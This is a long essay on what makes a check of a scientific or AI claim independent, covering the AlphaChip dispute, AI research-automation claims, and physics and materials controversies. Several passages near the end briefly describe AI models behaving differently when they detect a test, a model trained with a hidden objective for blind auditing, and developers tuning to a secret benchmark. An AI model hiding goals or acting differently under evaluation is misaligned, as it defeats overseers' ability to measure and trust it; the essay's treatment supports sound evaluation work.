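At the University of California San Diego, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to test AlphaChip from outside. Google's public code left out some parts and supplied others only as compiled programs without source code, so they reverse-engineered these. They found that simulated annealing, human designers and a commercial tool from Cadence generally produced better layouts. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) drew on this study and the unpublished Google draft to argue that the *Nature* paper had used weak baselines, reported results for only five of many TPU blocks, and not mentioned that its procedure started from component positions supplied by commercial software.

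Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run their method. AlphaChip improves by training on other chips before it lays out a new one, and the outside test had skipped this pre-training. They say that on one public design, a system without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. They also objected to the computing power, the length of training and the age of the test chips. The San Diego team then redid the experiments to address these objections. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

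| Point | Outside test, 2023 | AlphaChip authors' objection | Updated outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | The *Nature* system practised on 20 blocks for 48 hours | Used Google's released pre-trained model, and also pre-trained its own |
| Computing power | 26 processes collecting practice data, 8 graphics chips | *Nature* used 512 and 16 | 256 and 8, with longer runs |
| Length of training | 200 rounds | Training stopped before the system had finished learning | 400 rounds, with restarts when a run failed |
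| Test chips | 45 and 12 nanometre technology | Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres | Added 7 nanometre designs, one of them Google's own |

The result hardly changed. Across nine combinations of chip design and technology, simulated annealing achieved the best proxy cost in six, and it produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip did better on one timing measure in most cases. Cheng and colleagues reported that one large design took about 21,500 processor-hours with AlphaChip, 900 with annealing and under 3 with the Cadence tool.

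Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip at least as well as Google had on Ariane, a public design for which Google had published its own proxy cost. Google's figure was 0.787 (lower is better), and they got 0.761 from the pre-trained AlphaChip. Annealing still did better, at 0.750. Matching Google's figure gives them an answer to a defender who says the outsiders ran AlphaChip badly, which is the experimenter's regress again. Collins's laser builders had the same sort of check on competence, one that does not depend on who is right about the disputed comparison.

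Some of the authors' objections still apply to the updated test, which used half the graphics chips and half the data collectors of the original. Cheng and colleagues cite a paper by Google's own engineers to argue that this only makes the test take longer. They also excluded a newer version of AlphaChip from the main comparison, saying they were testing the 2021 claim. That version uses a better outside program to place the small cells. Nobody outside Google can run anything on the TPU blocks where the original success was reported.

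People on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Andrew Kahng, the senior member of the San Diego team, helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google's researchers claimed AlphaChip beat. Goldie and colleagues point out that Igor Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he had co-written the unpublished Google draft that his review treated as a separate source. A reader who counted the draft and the review as two independent sources would be counting Markov twice. The San Diego results deserve the most weight of the three because the team has published its code and test flows, and other researchers have repeated its annealing results.

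In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper warning that its performance claims were in question, and the researcher who had introduced the paper in the same issue retracted his article. The journal finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the authors, while Google DeepMind announced the name AlphaChip and the release of the pre-trained model in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the main concerns. He added that Google had not said which chips the model was trained on, so outsiders could not rule out that a test chip was among them.

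Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims as of November 2025. Google says it used AlphaChip for 10, 15 and then 25 blocks in three successive generations of TPU, and the chipmaker MediaTek says it has extended the method. This is decent evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it does not show that another method would have done worse. In *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that people could not call Google's claims wrong, but that the company could have published results on public benchmarks. Google did not provide any when the magazine asked.

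### What the colleagues' replication settled

The TF-Agents replication made it unlikely that AlphaChip's layouts came from a coding error or a lucky run, and it showed that competent engineers could rebuild the method. But the critics mostly dispute the claim that the method beats the alternatives. If the annealing baseline was badly set up, the replication could have matched every AlphaChip score and the comparison would still be wrong. Google's account of the replication covers the method and its results but no new baselines.

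Google had run a better-designed check two years earlier. According to a footnote in Goldie and colleagues' reply, in May 2020 engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed the sources. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

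This study was blinded, made a real comparison and used judges whose job was to build good chips. It is better evidence for AlphaChip than the replication. But Google says its licences forbid it to publish comparisons with the commercial tools, so it has not named the tools, and the blocks are secret. Readers learned of the study four years later from people defending their own paper, and readers cannot know whether Google ran other blind comparisons that came out differently.

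### Companies that measure their own automation

The same difficulty now affects a bigger claim, that AI is beginning to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is a reasonable argument for internal measurement, but outsiders must then rely on what the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this dependence as almost total.

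In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

A model might overrate work done by a similar model, but in an outside study described below, AI reviewers kept rejecting papers that AI agents had written. If one model rated every month by the same standard, a steady bias would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise would be more believable than the 26% figure. Anthropic could test the raters much as LIGO tested its analysts, by secretly including projects whose true division of labour someone had recorded beforehand. People who did not know Claude's rating could also judge a random sample, as could a competitor's model.

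Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, but still criticised the survey.

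OpenAI's claim differs because the company had set itself a deadline. In October 2025 it said that it aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Announcing a goal in advance makes it harder to change the goal later. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the measurements and judged the outcome, and missing a public deadline would have been embarrassing. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether a system that needs that much help qualifies as an intern depends on the definition, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

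### An outside test of AI researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question from outside the developer. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and six days to write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

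Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and stuck with poor ones. When AI reviewers objected, the agents mostly added caveats. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds of revision. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer could recognize a good paper or rejected everything. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

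The study is independent of the AI companies, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may have been biased. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Three of them are co-authors of the study, and a member of its core team had co-written one of the two original papers. The team has released the reviews, along with the agents' logs for the paper that is now public. It also asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance, and nearly everyone wrongly expected the engineering to fail, so the team did not simply find what it had expected.

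These results don't refute OpenAI's claim, which concerns well-defined tasks with a person in charge. Kirgis and colleagues tested open questions with almost no help, on two papers and with models that newer ones have since overtaken. But their study does show how much the results depend on the choice of task, and OpenAI chose the tasks for its own claim. Kirgis and colleagues also noticed that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reports the model's tests and risks, did not mention its help in training a smaller model, though OpenAI had advertised this help and said it saved researchers several weeks.

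### Rivals as checkers

A competitor's staff have the skills of insiders but don't work for the developer. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

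Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but that o3, OpenAI's specialised reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. It also found them worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards.

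A rival has a motive to find fault, so its praise is more credible than its criticism. Anthropic's favourable findings on o3 are therefore stronger evidence than its criticism of GPT-4o, especially because Anthropic had developed its tests on Claude and knew better how to get good behaviour from its own models.

Rivals can also have reasons to be gentle. Each company knew that the other was about to publish on its models, and both would suffer if the public decided that all such models were dangerous. Each also depended on the other for access. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary use of Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. It said it would still allow safety testing. The two companies also share many training methods and ideas about what a safety test should look for, so they would make some of the same errors. The exercise covered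 models already on sale, so it could not have checked anything like the Automation Index, which depends on internal records that neither company would show a competitor.

### When internal work deserves weight

An internal check deserves real weight if the staff who ran it could have reported a failure and the public would have heard about it. That requires checkers who did not build the system and whose managers are not responsible for its launch. They should fix their method and threshold before they see the results, and the company should commit to publishing the outcome either way. The checkers also have to test the disputed part of the claim, which for AlphaChip meant building new baselines.

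AI developers can run this kind of blind test too. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it. Three succeeded, and Anthropic also reported the fourth team's failure. As with LIGO's injections, somebody knew the right answer and could tell if a team had failed.

Even a check of this quality should be labeled "internal". Readers usually have only the company's word that the blinding held and that no other results went unpublished. Management can also remove the protections, and it has the most reason to do so when a test threatens an important launch. Calling such work independent can also do harm, because people then use it to outweigh other evidence. Google's committee did this when it counted colleagues' reproduction of AlphaChip as independent and used it as evidence against the engineers who disagreed. A developer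 could instead state beside each result in a system card that its own staff ran the test, and say whether they worked blind and whether they fixed the analysis in advance.

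## Is a test independent if the claimant supplies the sample, the data or the apparatus?

An evaluator who takes no orders from a company may still depend on it for the thing being tested. METR's staff, for example, drew their own conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied most of the records. Physicists and chemists often have this problem, because a new material or device may exist in only one laboratory. Their disputes show which mistakes evaluators miss when the claimant supplies part of the test.

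The table sets out a rough ladder of checks. With each row, the evaluator produces more of the evidence afresh.

| Check | What the claimant still controls | Faults that can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of the claimant's data | The sample, the instruments and the choice of data to release | Bad samples, bad measurements, missing data |
| Measurement on the claimant's sample | How the sample came about and which one to lend | A mislabelled, impure or unusual sample |
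| Test of the claimant's device, with the claimant taking part | The device and often the site, fuel and power supply | Hidden inputs, interference, errors built into the set-up |
| New sample made from the claimant's recipe | The recipe | Side effects of the recipe that look like the claimed effect |
| Different method of measurement | Ideally only the wording of the claim | Mistakes in a theory that both methods rely on |

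The order is not strict. An inventor who helps test his own device has more chances to interfere than a physicist who mails a sample to another city, even though the device test produces more new data. A reanalysis can also settle a dispute outright if the claimant hands over everything.

### Reanalysing the data: A-Lab

A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the pattern with the one expected from the target compound to check whether the synthesis worked, and adjusts the conditions if it did not. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 that computer models had predicted. Human intervention raised the count to 43.

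Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the evidence for all 43 of A-Lab's claimed successes and concluded that none was a new material. Another structure, or a mixture of known compounds, may match a measured pattern just as well as the predicted structure does, so they looked for known materials that could explain each pattern. In about two thirds of the cases, they thought A-Lab had probably made a known "disordered" compound, in which two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The computer models had predicted an ordered version, in which each element has its own positions.

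Part of the mistake came from how the A-Lab team defined "new". It chose targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted compounds, and counted a target as new if the database marked it as theoretical. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so a material that chemists already knew in disordered form could be counted as new. Another laboratory that accepted this definition could have repeated every synthesis and made the same mistake.

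In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and re-examined the other 40 reported successes by hand. They upheld 36 and called four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

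The reanalysis by outsiders therefore settled the question of novelty, since the team no longer claims to have discovered dozens of materials unknown to science. But the two sides still disagree about which compounds A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues think the software misidentified most of them, while the team says the software was right nine times out of ten. Reviewers checked the team's second analysis, which makes it better evidence than an unreviewed defence, but the team was still assessing its own results.

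Reanalyzing the same X-ray patterns may not settle this disagreement. X-rays respond to the number of electrons in an atom, so they can barely distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one when the elements involved have similar numbers of electrons. Somebody would have to test the powders again with another technique.

### Borrowing the sample: lutetium hydride

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. Known superconductors work only at very low temperatures or very high pressures. In March 2023, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of lutetium and hydrogen with a little nitrogen was superconducting at 294 kelvin (21 °C) and 1 gigapascal, about ten thousand atmospheres.

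Nilesh Salke and others in Russell Hemley's group at the University of Illinois Chicago made their own measurements of material from Dias's laboratory. Their paper, *Evidence for near ambient superconductivity in the Lu-N-H system* (2023), supported the claim.

Hemley's group measured resistance with its own equipment, so it would probably have noticed if Dias's group had wired its equipment badly or made up its readings. But it had to trust Dias about what the material was and how his laboratory had made it. That required a lot of trust because, according to *Search for ambient superconductivity in the Lu-N-H system* (2023), X-ray analysis had found two different compounds in nearly all of the original samples.

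A sudden change in resistance can also be real and have nothing to do with superconductivity. *The near room-temperature upsurge of electrical resistivity in Lu-H-N is not superconductivity* (2023) attributes the signal to a switch between a metal and a poor conductor. If that is right, two laboratories could measure the resistance of the same sample correctly and still wrongly conclude that it is a superconductor.

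Groups that made their own material did not find superconductivity. Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy*, made a nitrogen-doped compound that behaved like an ordinary metal. *Anatomy of the band structure of the newest apparent near-ambient superconductor LuH3-xNx* (2023) reports that they found no superconductivity down to 10 kelvin at pressures from 1 to 6 gigapascals. Another group compressed a sample it had made from lutetium foil and a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen gas. *No evidence of superconductivity in the compressed sample* (2023) reports no sign of superconductivity in that sample's resistance or magnetic behaviour.

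Dias's defenders could answer that these groups had made the wrong compound, and the borrowed sample made that answer somewhat more plausible. This is Collins's experimenter's regress again. If only one laboratory can make material that works, researchers cannot tell by measuring more of it whether the other laboratories are incompetent or that laboratory's samples are odd.

Dias's co-authors did most to end the dispute. *Nature* retracted the paper in November 2023 at the request of eight of its eleven authors, who said it did not accurately describe the measurements, the data processing or the origin of the materials. Hemley's group had been unable to check the materials' origin. A university investigation later found that Dias had committed research misconduct.

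### Testing with the inventor present: the E-Cat

Andrea Rossi, an Italian inventor, said that his "E-Cat" produced large amounts of heat from nickel and hydrogen through an unknown nuclear reaction. *Indication of anomalous heat energy production in a reactor device* (Levi, Foschi and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of one version. Most of the testers worked at universities in Bologna, Uppsala and Stockholm. The device was a tube of nickel powder, a little hydrogen and undisclosed additives, heated by electric coils. The testers calculated its heat output from thermal camera images of its surface, recorded every second. They reported more heat than the electricity could account for. Even on their most cautious assumptions, they found that the device produced ten times as much energy for its size and weight as any conventional source.

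The test included a good control. In a 116-hour run, the team also heated the tube without its active charge and found no extra heat. If the cameras had simply overstated every temperature, the empty tube should have shown an excess too. But the control works only if everything else stays the same, including how power reaches the coils, and Rossi treated the power supply's pattern as a trade secret.

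Ericsson and Pomp (2013), in *Comments on the report "Indications of anomalous heat energy production..."*, objected that the circumstances and the people involved made the test "far from being an independent one". They were nuclear physicists at Uppsala, where several of the testers worked. They pointed out that the claim required new physics in several areas at once, including a nuclear reaction without radiation and a material with extreme properties, and thought a faulty measurement was a much simpler explanation.

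Most of the same team ran a longer test in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2014. They again reported excess heat, and said the mix of nickel and lithium isotopes in the fuel had changed, as it might after a nuclear reaction. They held this test away from Rossi's premises, but by the team's own account he helped put in the fuel, start and stop the reactor, and take the powder out. The isotope analysis therefore could not show that the powder had changed inside the reactor, because Rossi, who had the most to gain, had handled it before and after. Critics also argued that the team had misjudged how strongly the ceramic surface radiates at the wavelengths their camera could detect, which would make the device look hotter than it was.

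No single experiment settled whether Rossi's device worked. Industrial Heat, an American company that had paid him more than $10 million for a licence, said in 2016 that it had tried for over three years to substantiate his results without success. Rossi sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. The lawsuit gave Industrial Heat a motive to disparage the device, but the company had wanted it to work for years before that.

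Rossi could have gotten a better test without revealing his secret, because for a claim about energy, controlling what goes into and comes out of the device matters more than knowing what is inside. Outsiders could have put a sealed E-Cat in their own building, supplied the electricity through their own meters, and measured all the heat with a calorimeter, an enclosure that captures it.

### Following the recipe: LK-99

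In July 2023 a team in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. The team posted its recipe, which used common ingredients and a furnace, and laboratories around the world soon made their own samples. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), which appeared in August, reports that none of these efforts had reproduced the claimed superconductivity.

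Some laboratories that tested the LK-99 claim reproduced the anomalies behind it. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) describes samples that closely followed the published recipe and showed the same electrical and magnetic anomalies as the Korean ones. The new laboratories had their own ingredients, furnaces and instruments, and no reason to want the claim to be true, but they still got the misleading signals because the cause was in the recipe.

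The recipe also produces copper sulfide (Cu2S) as an impurity. When cooled through about 385 kelvin (112 °C), this impurity changes its crystal structure and its resistivity falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On a graph, this drop can look like the onset of superconductivity, though the resistance never reaches zero.

Physicists established this by separating the impurity from the compound in several ways. In *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O containing Cu2S* (2023), researchers at the Institute of Physics in Beijing report that they measured pure copper sulfide and a mixture of copper sulfide with the compound, and reproduced the sharp drop in resistivity. Another group washed the copper sulfide out of its samples with ammonia solution. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) concludes that the remaining material is a semiconductor that magnets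 weakly repel. The group that had replicated the anomalies also made a sample with no copper sulfide in it. Its resistivity was more than 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, which makes it an excellent insulator, and it showed none of the anomalies.

The explanation took weeks to find, whereas the sapphire measurements had stayed in dispute for about 20 years. The open recipe and cheap ingredients were much of the reason. But counting successful and failed replications would not have settled the dispute, because a laboratory that copied the recipe faithfully was more likely to see the false signals. Researchers settled it by finding the cause of those signals and showing that they appeared when the cause was present and disappeared when it was absent.

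### Changing the method

A different kind of measurement can expose faults that repeating the same test on a fresh sample could miss. Superconductors, for example, have zero electrical resistance and also expel magnetic fields, and the two properties can be tested separately. A bad electrical contact might make the resistance appear to be zero, but it would not expel a magnetic field. For A-Lab's powders, a chemist could measure which elements are present and in what proportions, as well as how the crystal scatters X-rays. Leeman and colleagues note that several learned societies already ask for such evidence with a new compound.

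It can be hard to tell whether two methods are independent. Both may rely on the same theory, or researchers may use one method to decide where to apply the other. The second problem recurs throughout the long dispute over Majorana particles.

### The Majorana paper of 2018

In 1937 the physicist Ettore Majorana proposed a particle that would be its own antiparticle. Physicists have since looked for something that behaves this way at the ends of a very thin wire in contact with a superconductor, where many electrons acting together could form what they call a Majorana state. A quantum computer could store information across both ends of the wire, so that a disturbance at one end would not destroy it. Microsoft has spent nearly two decades on this approach. However, ordinary defects in a wire can produce signals very similar to those of a Majorana state.

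*Quantized Majorana conductance*, a 2018 *Nature* paper from Leo Kouwenhoven's group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, seemed to have found a signal that was hard to fake. Theory predicts that with no voltage applied, the wire's conductance should reach 2*e*²/*h*, where *e* is the charge of an electron and *h* is Planck's constant, and stay there while the experimenters vary other settings. The group reported such a plateau.

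Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, physicists who had both worked at Delft, asked for the full data. They found that the paper had left out measurements that undercut its claim. Over a wider range of settings, the conductance continued past the predicted value. *Nature* published a warning in 2020, and in March 2021 the authors retracted the paper and apologised for insufficient scientific rigour. Four outside physicists who examined the case thought the authors had most likely got caught up in the excitement and overlooked data that did not fit.

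Reanalysis is the weakest check on the ladder, but it was enough here. Frolov and Mourik didn't need to build another wire, because they obtained data that the authors had not chosen to publish. Someone who recalculated only the published figures would have confirmed the plateau. Whether the claimant selects the data therefore matters greatly for a reanalysis.

The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft's quantum computing technology called into question, again* reports that *Nature* has retracted two Microsoft-backed papers and that editors have attached alerts to two others, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Microsoft told reporters that the retracted work took place outside its laboratories and that it had not reviewed the data before publication. But Kouwenhoven was a Microsoft employee when the 2018 paper appeared, so the company was more than a distant sponsor.

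### Microsoft's claim of 2025

On 19 February 2025 Microsoft announced in a press release that its Majorana 1 chip contained the first topological qubits, which are units of quantum information based on Majorana states. According to Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft's new topological quantum chip*, the company did not share supporting data with the announcement. A paper published in *Nature* at the same time claimed less. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim told Fortune (2025) that there was a "massive disconnect" between the press release and the paper. *Nature*'s editors had stated in a note added to the published peer reviews that the results were not evidence of Majorana states.

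In the paper's experiment, Microsoft's physicists first used their own procedure, the topological gap protocol, to search for a promising combination of magnetic field and voltage. The protocol uses measurements of how well the wire conducts at and between its ends to look for signs of an energy gap, a range of energies in which the wire has no available states. Without this gap, stray electrons would ruin the stored information. The physicists then measured the wire's capacitance at the chosen settings. The signal jumped between two levels, which they interpreted as the wire switching between an even and an odd number of electrons. They acknowledged in the paper that this measurement alone could not show that the states were topological.

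Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, reanalysed the conductance data, which Microsoft had released separately but left out of the paper. *Nature* received his critique in March 2025 and published it in June 2026 with a reply from Microsoft. Legg's *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport* argues that the protocol gives inconsistent answers. For one device, Microsoft's paper showed a gap at the settings of interest. When Legg applied the protocol to data from the same device with its junctions tuned differently, it classified the same region as having no gap.

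He also found errors in the code. The plotting program highlighted only the largest promising region in each device, and another step wrongly treated the voltages as symmetrical around zero. When Legg corrected both, more regions passed. In one device, Microsoft had taken its capacitance measurement in a small secondary region and had not tried the larger ones. A reviewer had asked whether there were other regions where things had not worked out, and Microsoft had answered that it had investigated the only region to pass within the range it explored. Nobody had checked whether the other regions showed the same signal, as they should have if the theory was right.

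Microsoft replied that the protocol was only a way to find good settings and played no part in interpreting the capacitance signal. It said a wire without a gap could not produce a stable signal of that kind. It admitted a minor bug, but said the correction changed more than 96% of the extracted gap values by less than 5 microelectronvolts and left the chosen region classified as gapped. It had also repeated the capacitance measurement on the same device and on a second one. As expected, the signal disappeared when the team weakened the magnetic field or cut the loop in the circuit. Microsoft complained that Legg had offered no other model to explain the signal.

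Its earlier answer, *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025), also defended the conductance data. It said that the data showed a gap and that separate measurements showed little disorder in the wires.

Both sides have a point, partly because they are discussing different measurements. Legg's evidence seriously weakens the protocol, but he did not reanalyse the capacitance signal, and Microsoft's controls make a trivial explanation of that signal less plausible. The capacitance measurement is only partly a different method, because it uses another physical quantity but was taken by the same team on the same devices, at settings that the disputed protocol had picked. Legg also objects that using the capacitance signal to prove the gap afterwards reverses the order of the paper's original argument. On the published evidence, Microsoft has an interesting signal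 but has not shown that it comes from Majorana states.

### A confidential review

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has seen evidence that the public has not. In February 2025, two weeks before the Majorana 1 announcement, it chose Microsoft and PsiQuantum for the last stage of a quantum computing programme, after an analysis that involved an independent verification team (DARPA, 2025). Defense News (2025) reported that more than 50 experts from industry, government and science had taken part. According to PostQuantum, the government evaluators came from institutions such as the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories.

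Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, cited this review in answer to Legg. In a statement to Howlett for *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (2026), he said that DARPA had independently evaluated the company's public and proprietary results.

Such reviewers can be independent and can have far better access than Legg. But they were asking whether Microsoft's approach might lead to a useful computer, and someone could reasonably believe it might while doubting that the devices of 2025 contained Majorana states. The main verification is also supposed to happen in the last stage, whose goal DARPA describes as the "verification and validation of an industrially useful quantum computer". DARPA shares its findings within the US government, so outsiders cannot see which of Microsoft's results its experts accepted or what reservations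 they had. Its review is a decent reason to take Microsoft's programme seriously, but it does very little to resolve the dispute over the *Nature* paper.

In June 2026, three weeks before Legg's critique appeared, Microsoft announced a successor chip, Majorana 2, and said it would have a working quantum system by 2029. *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026) described the announcement as part of a trend of bold claims followed by little evidence. After the critique appeared, Frolov said the 2025 paper probably needed retracting too, but *Nature* has not retracted it. Nayak told Reuters that Microsoft regularly uses its code to set up chips that now carry out quantum computing operations, and compared the doubters to people arguing about whether flight is possible while standing next to an aeroplane.

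A working quantum computer would be the best kind of different method because, like Collins's laser, it would succeed or fail in a way both sides could recognise. But outsiders would have to be able to run it on problems they chose. By late 2026 DARPA thought it more likely than not that at least one company would build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, but it did not name any company.

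### What evaluators of AI can borrow

Most outside evaluators test an AI model by sending prompts through its developer's interface, while the model stays on the developer's computers. This resembles testing a borrowed sample, but the evaluator has less control. Hemley's group had Dias's material in its own laboratory, whereas an AI developer can change the model between two measurements, place filters in front of it and read every question the evaluator asks.

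Hosted models change over time. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Critics thought this reflected a change in how the model answered more than a loss of ability. Either way, a test result from March was a poor guide to the June version. Developers can reduce this problem by offering dated versions that they promise not to alter, though an evaluator has to trust that the label is accurate.

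Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The evaluator then has a copy that the developer can neither alter nor watch. This is better in one respect than anything the physicists had, because other laboratories can test an identical copy and testing doesn't use it up. But the evaluator can't tell from the weights how the developer made the model, which was Markov's complaint about the AlphaChip model Google released. A downloaded copy may also differ from the service customers use, which can include extra instructions, tools and filters.

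Making a fresh sample would mean training the model again. The San Diego team could do this with AlphaChip because the system was small enough. A well-funded group could also retrain the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes their training data and code. Nearly no one could do the same for the largest commercial models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The company's technical report did not disclose the model's size, its training data or its training method, so even a rival laboratory with enough money would lack the information needed to repeat the training.

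The other checks are easier to apply to AI. An analyst who recalculates Anthropic's growth rate from Anthropic's scores is doing a reanalysis and should ask, as Frolov and Mourik did, whether there are more data. A test run on the developer's computers with its engineers' help is close to the E-Cat arrangement. Evaluators can improve it by bringing their own test questions and recording the outputs themselves, even if the developer keeps the model's design secret.

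Evaluators can also change the method, for example by timing employees instead of asking them how much AI speeds them up. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR had experienced programmers do tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current speeds. However, timing the work revealed an error that asking more employees would not have.

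A claim about a superconductor covers every properly made sample, so making another one tests the claim directly. The analogy with materials fails for a safety claim, which usually concerns one particular model. A model retrained from the same recipe could behave differently because of small differences in training, so its good behaviour would not prove that the original was safe. Access to the original may therefore be more useful than the ability to make another, the reverse of the situation with LK-99.

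Unlike a sample of lutetium hydride, an AI model can also respond to being tested. Some models produce text that identifies a situation as a probable test, and they may behave differently outside it. Having a copy of the weights lets evaluators look for signs of this problem inside the model, but it doesn't remove the problem. Evaluators also have no equivalent of zero resistance, a sharp criterion that everyone agreed on before the measurements began, so two evaluators can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it is safe.

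## When is an AI benchmark score independently verified?

Claims about what a model can do are easier to check than claims about its safety, because a benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring rule in advance. But producing a score involves several jobs: writing the test and keeping the answer key, running the model, marking its answers, and choosing which runs to publish. An outsider who takes over one of these jobs protects the score only against problems that arise in that job.

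### Who wrote the test, and who can see it?

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept the problems secret to keep them out of training data, and the mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%.

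That same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised, and Fortune (2025) quotes him admitting that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

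Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch conceded that the agreement never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company.

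OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers, although Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company with unlimited access to a test can also run it on many versions of a model during development and keep whichever changes raise the score. The final score then overstates how well the model would do on new problems, even if the model never trains on the test problems. OpenAI's competitors could not tune their models to the test in this way.

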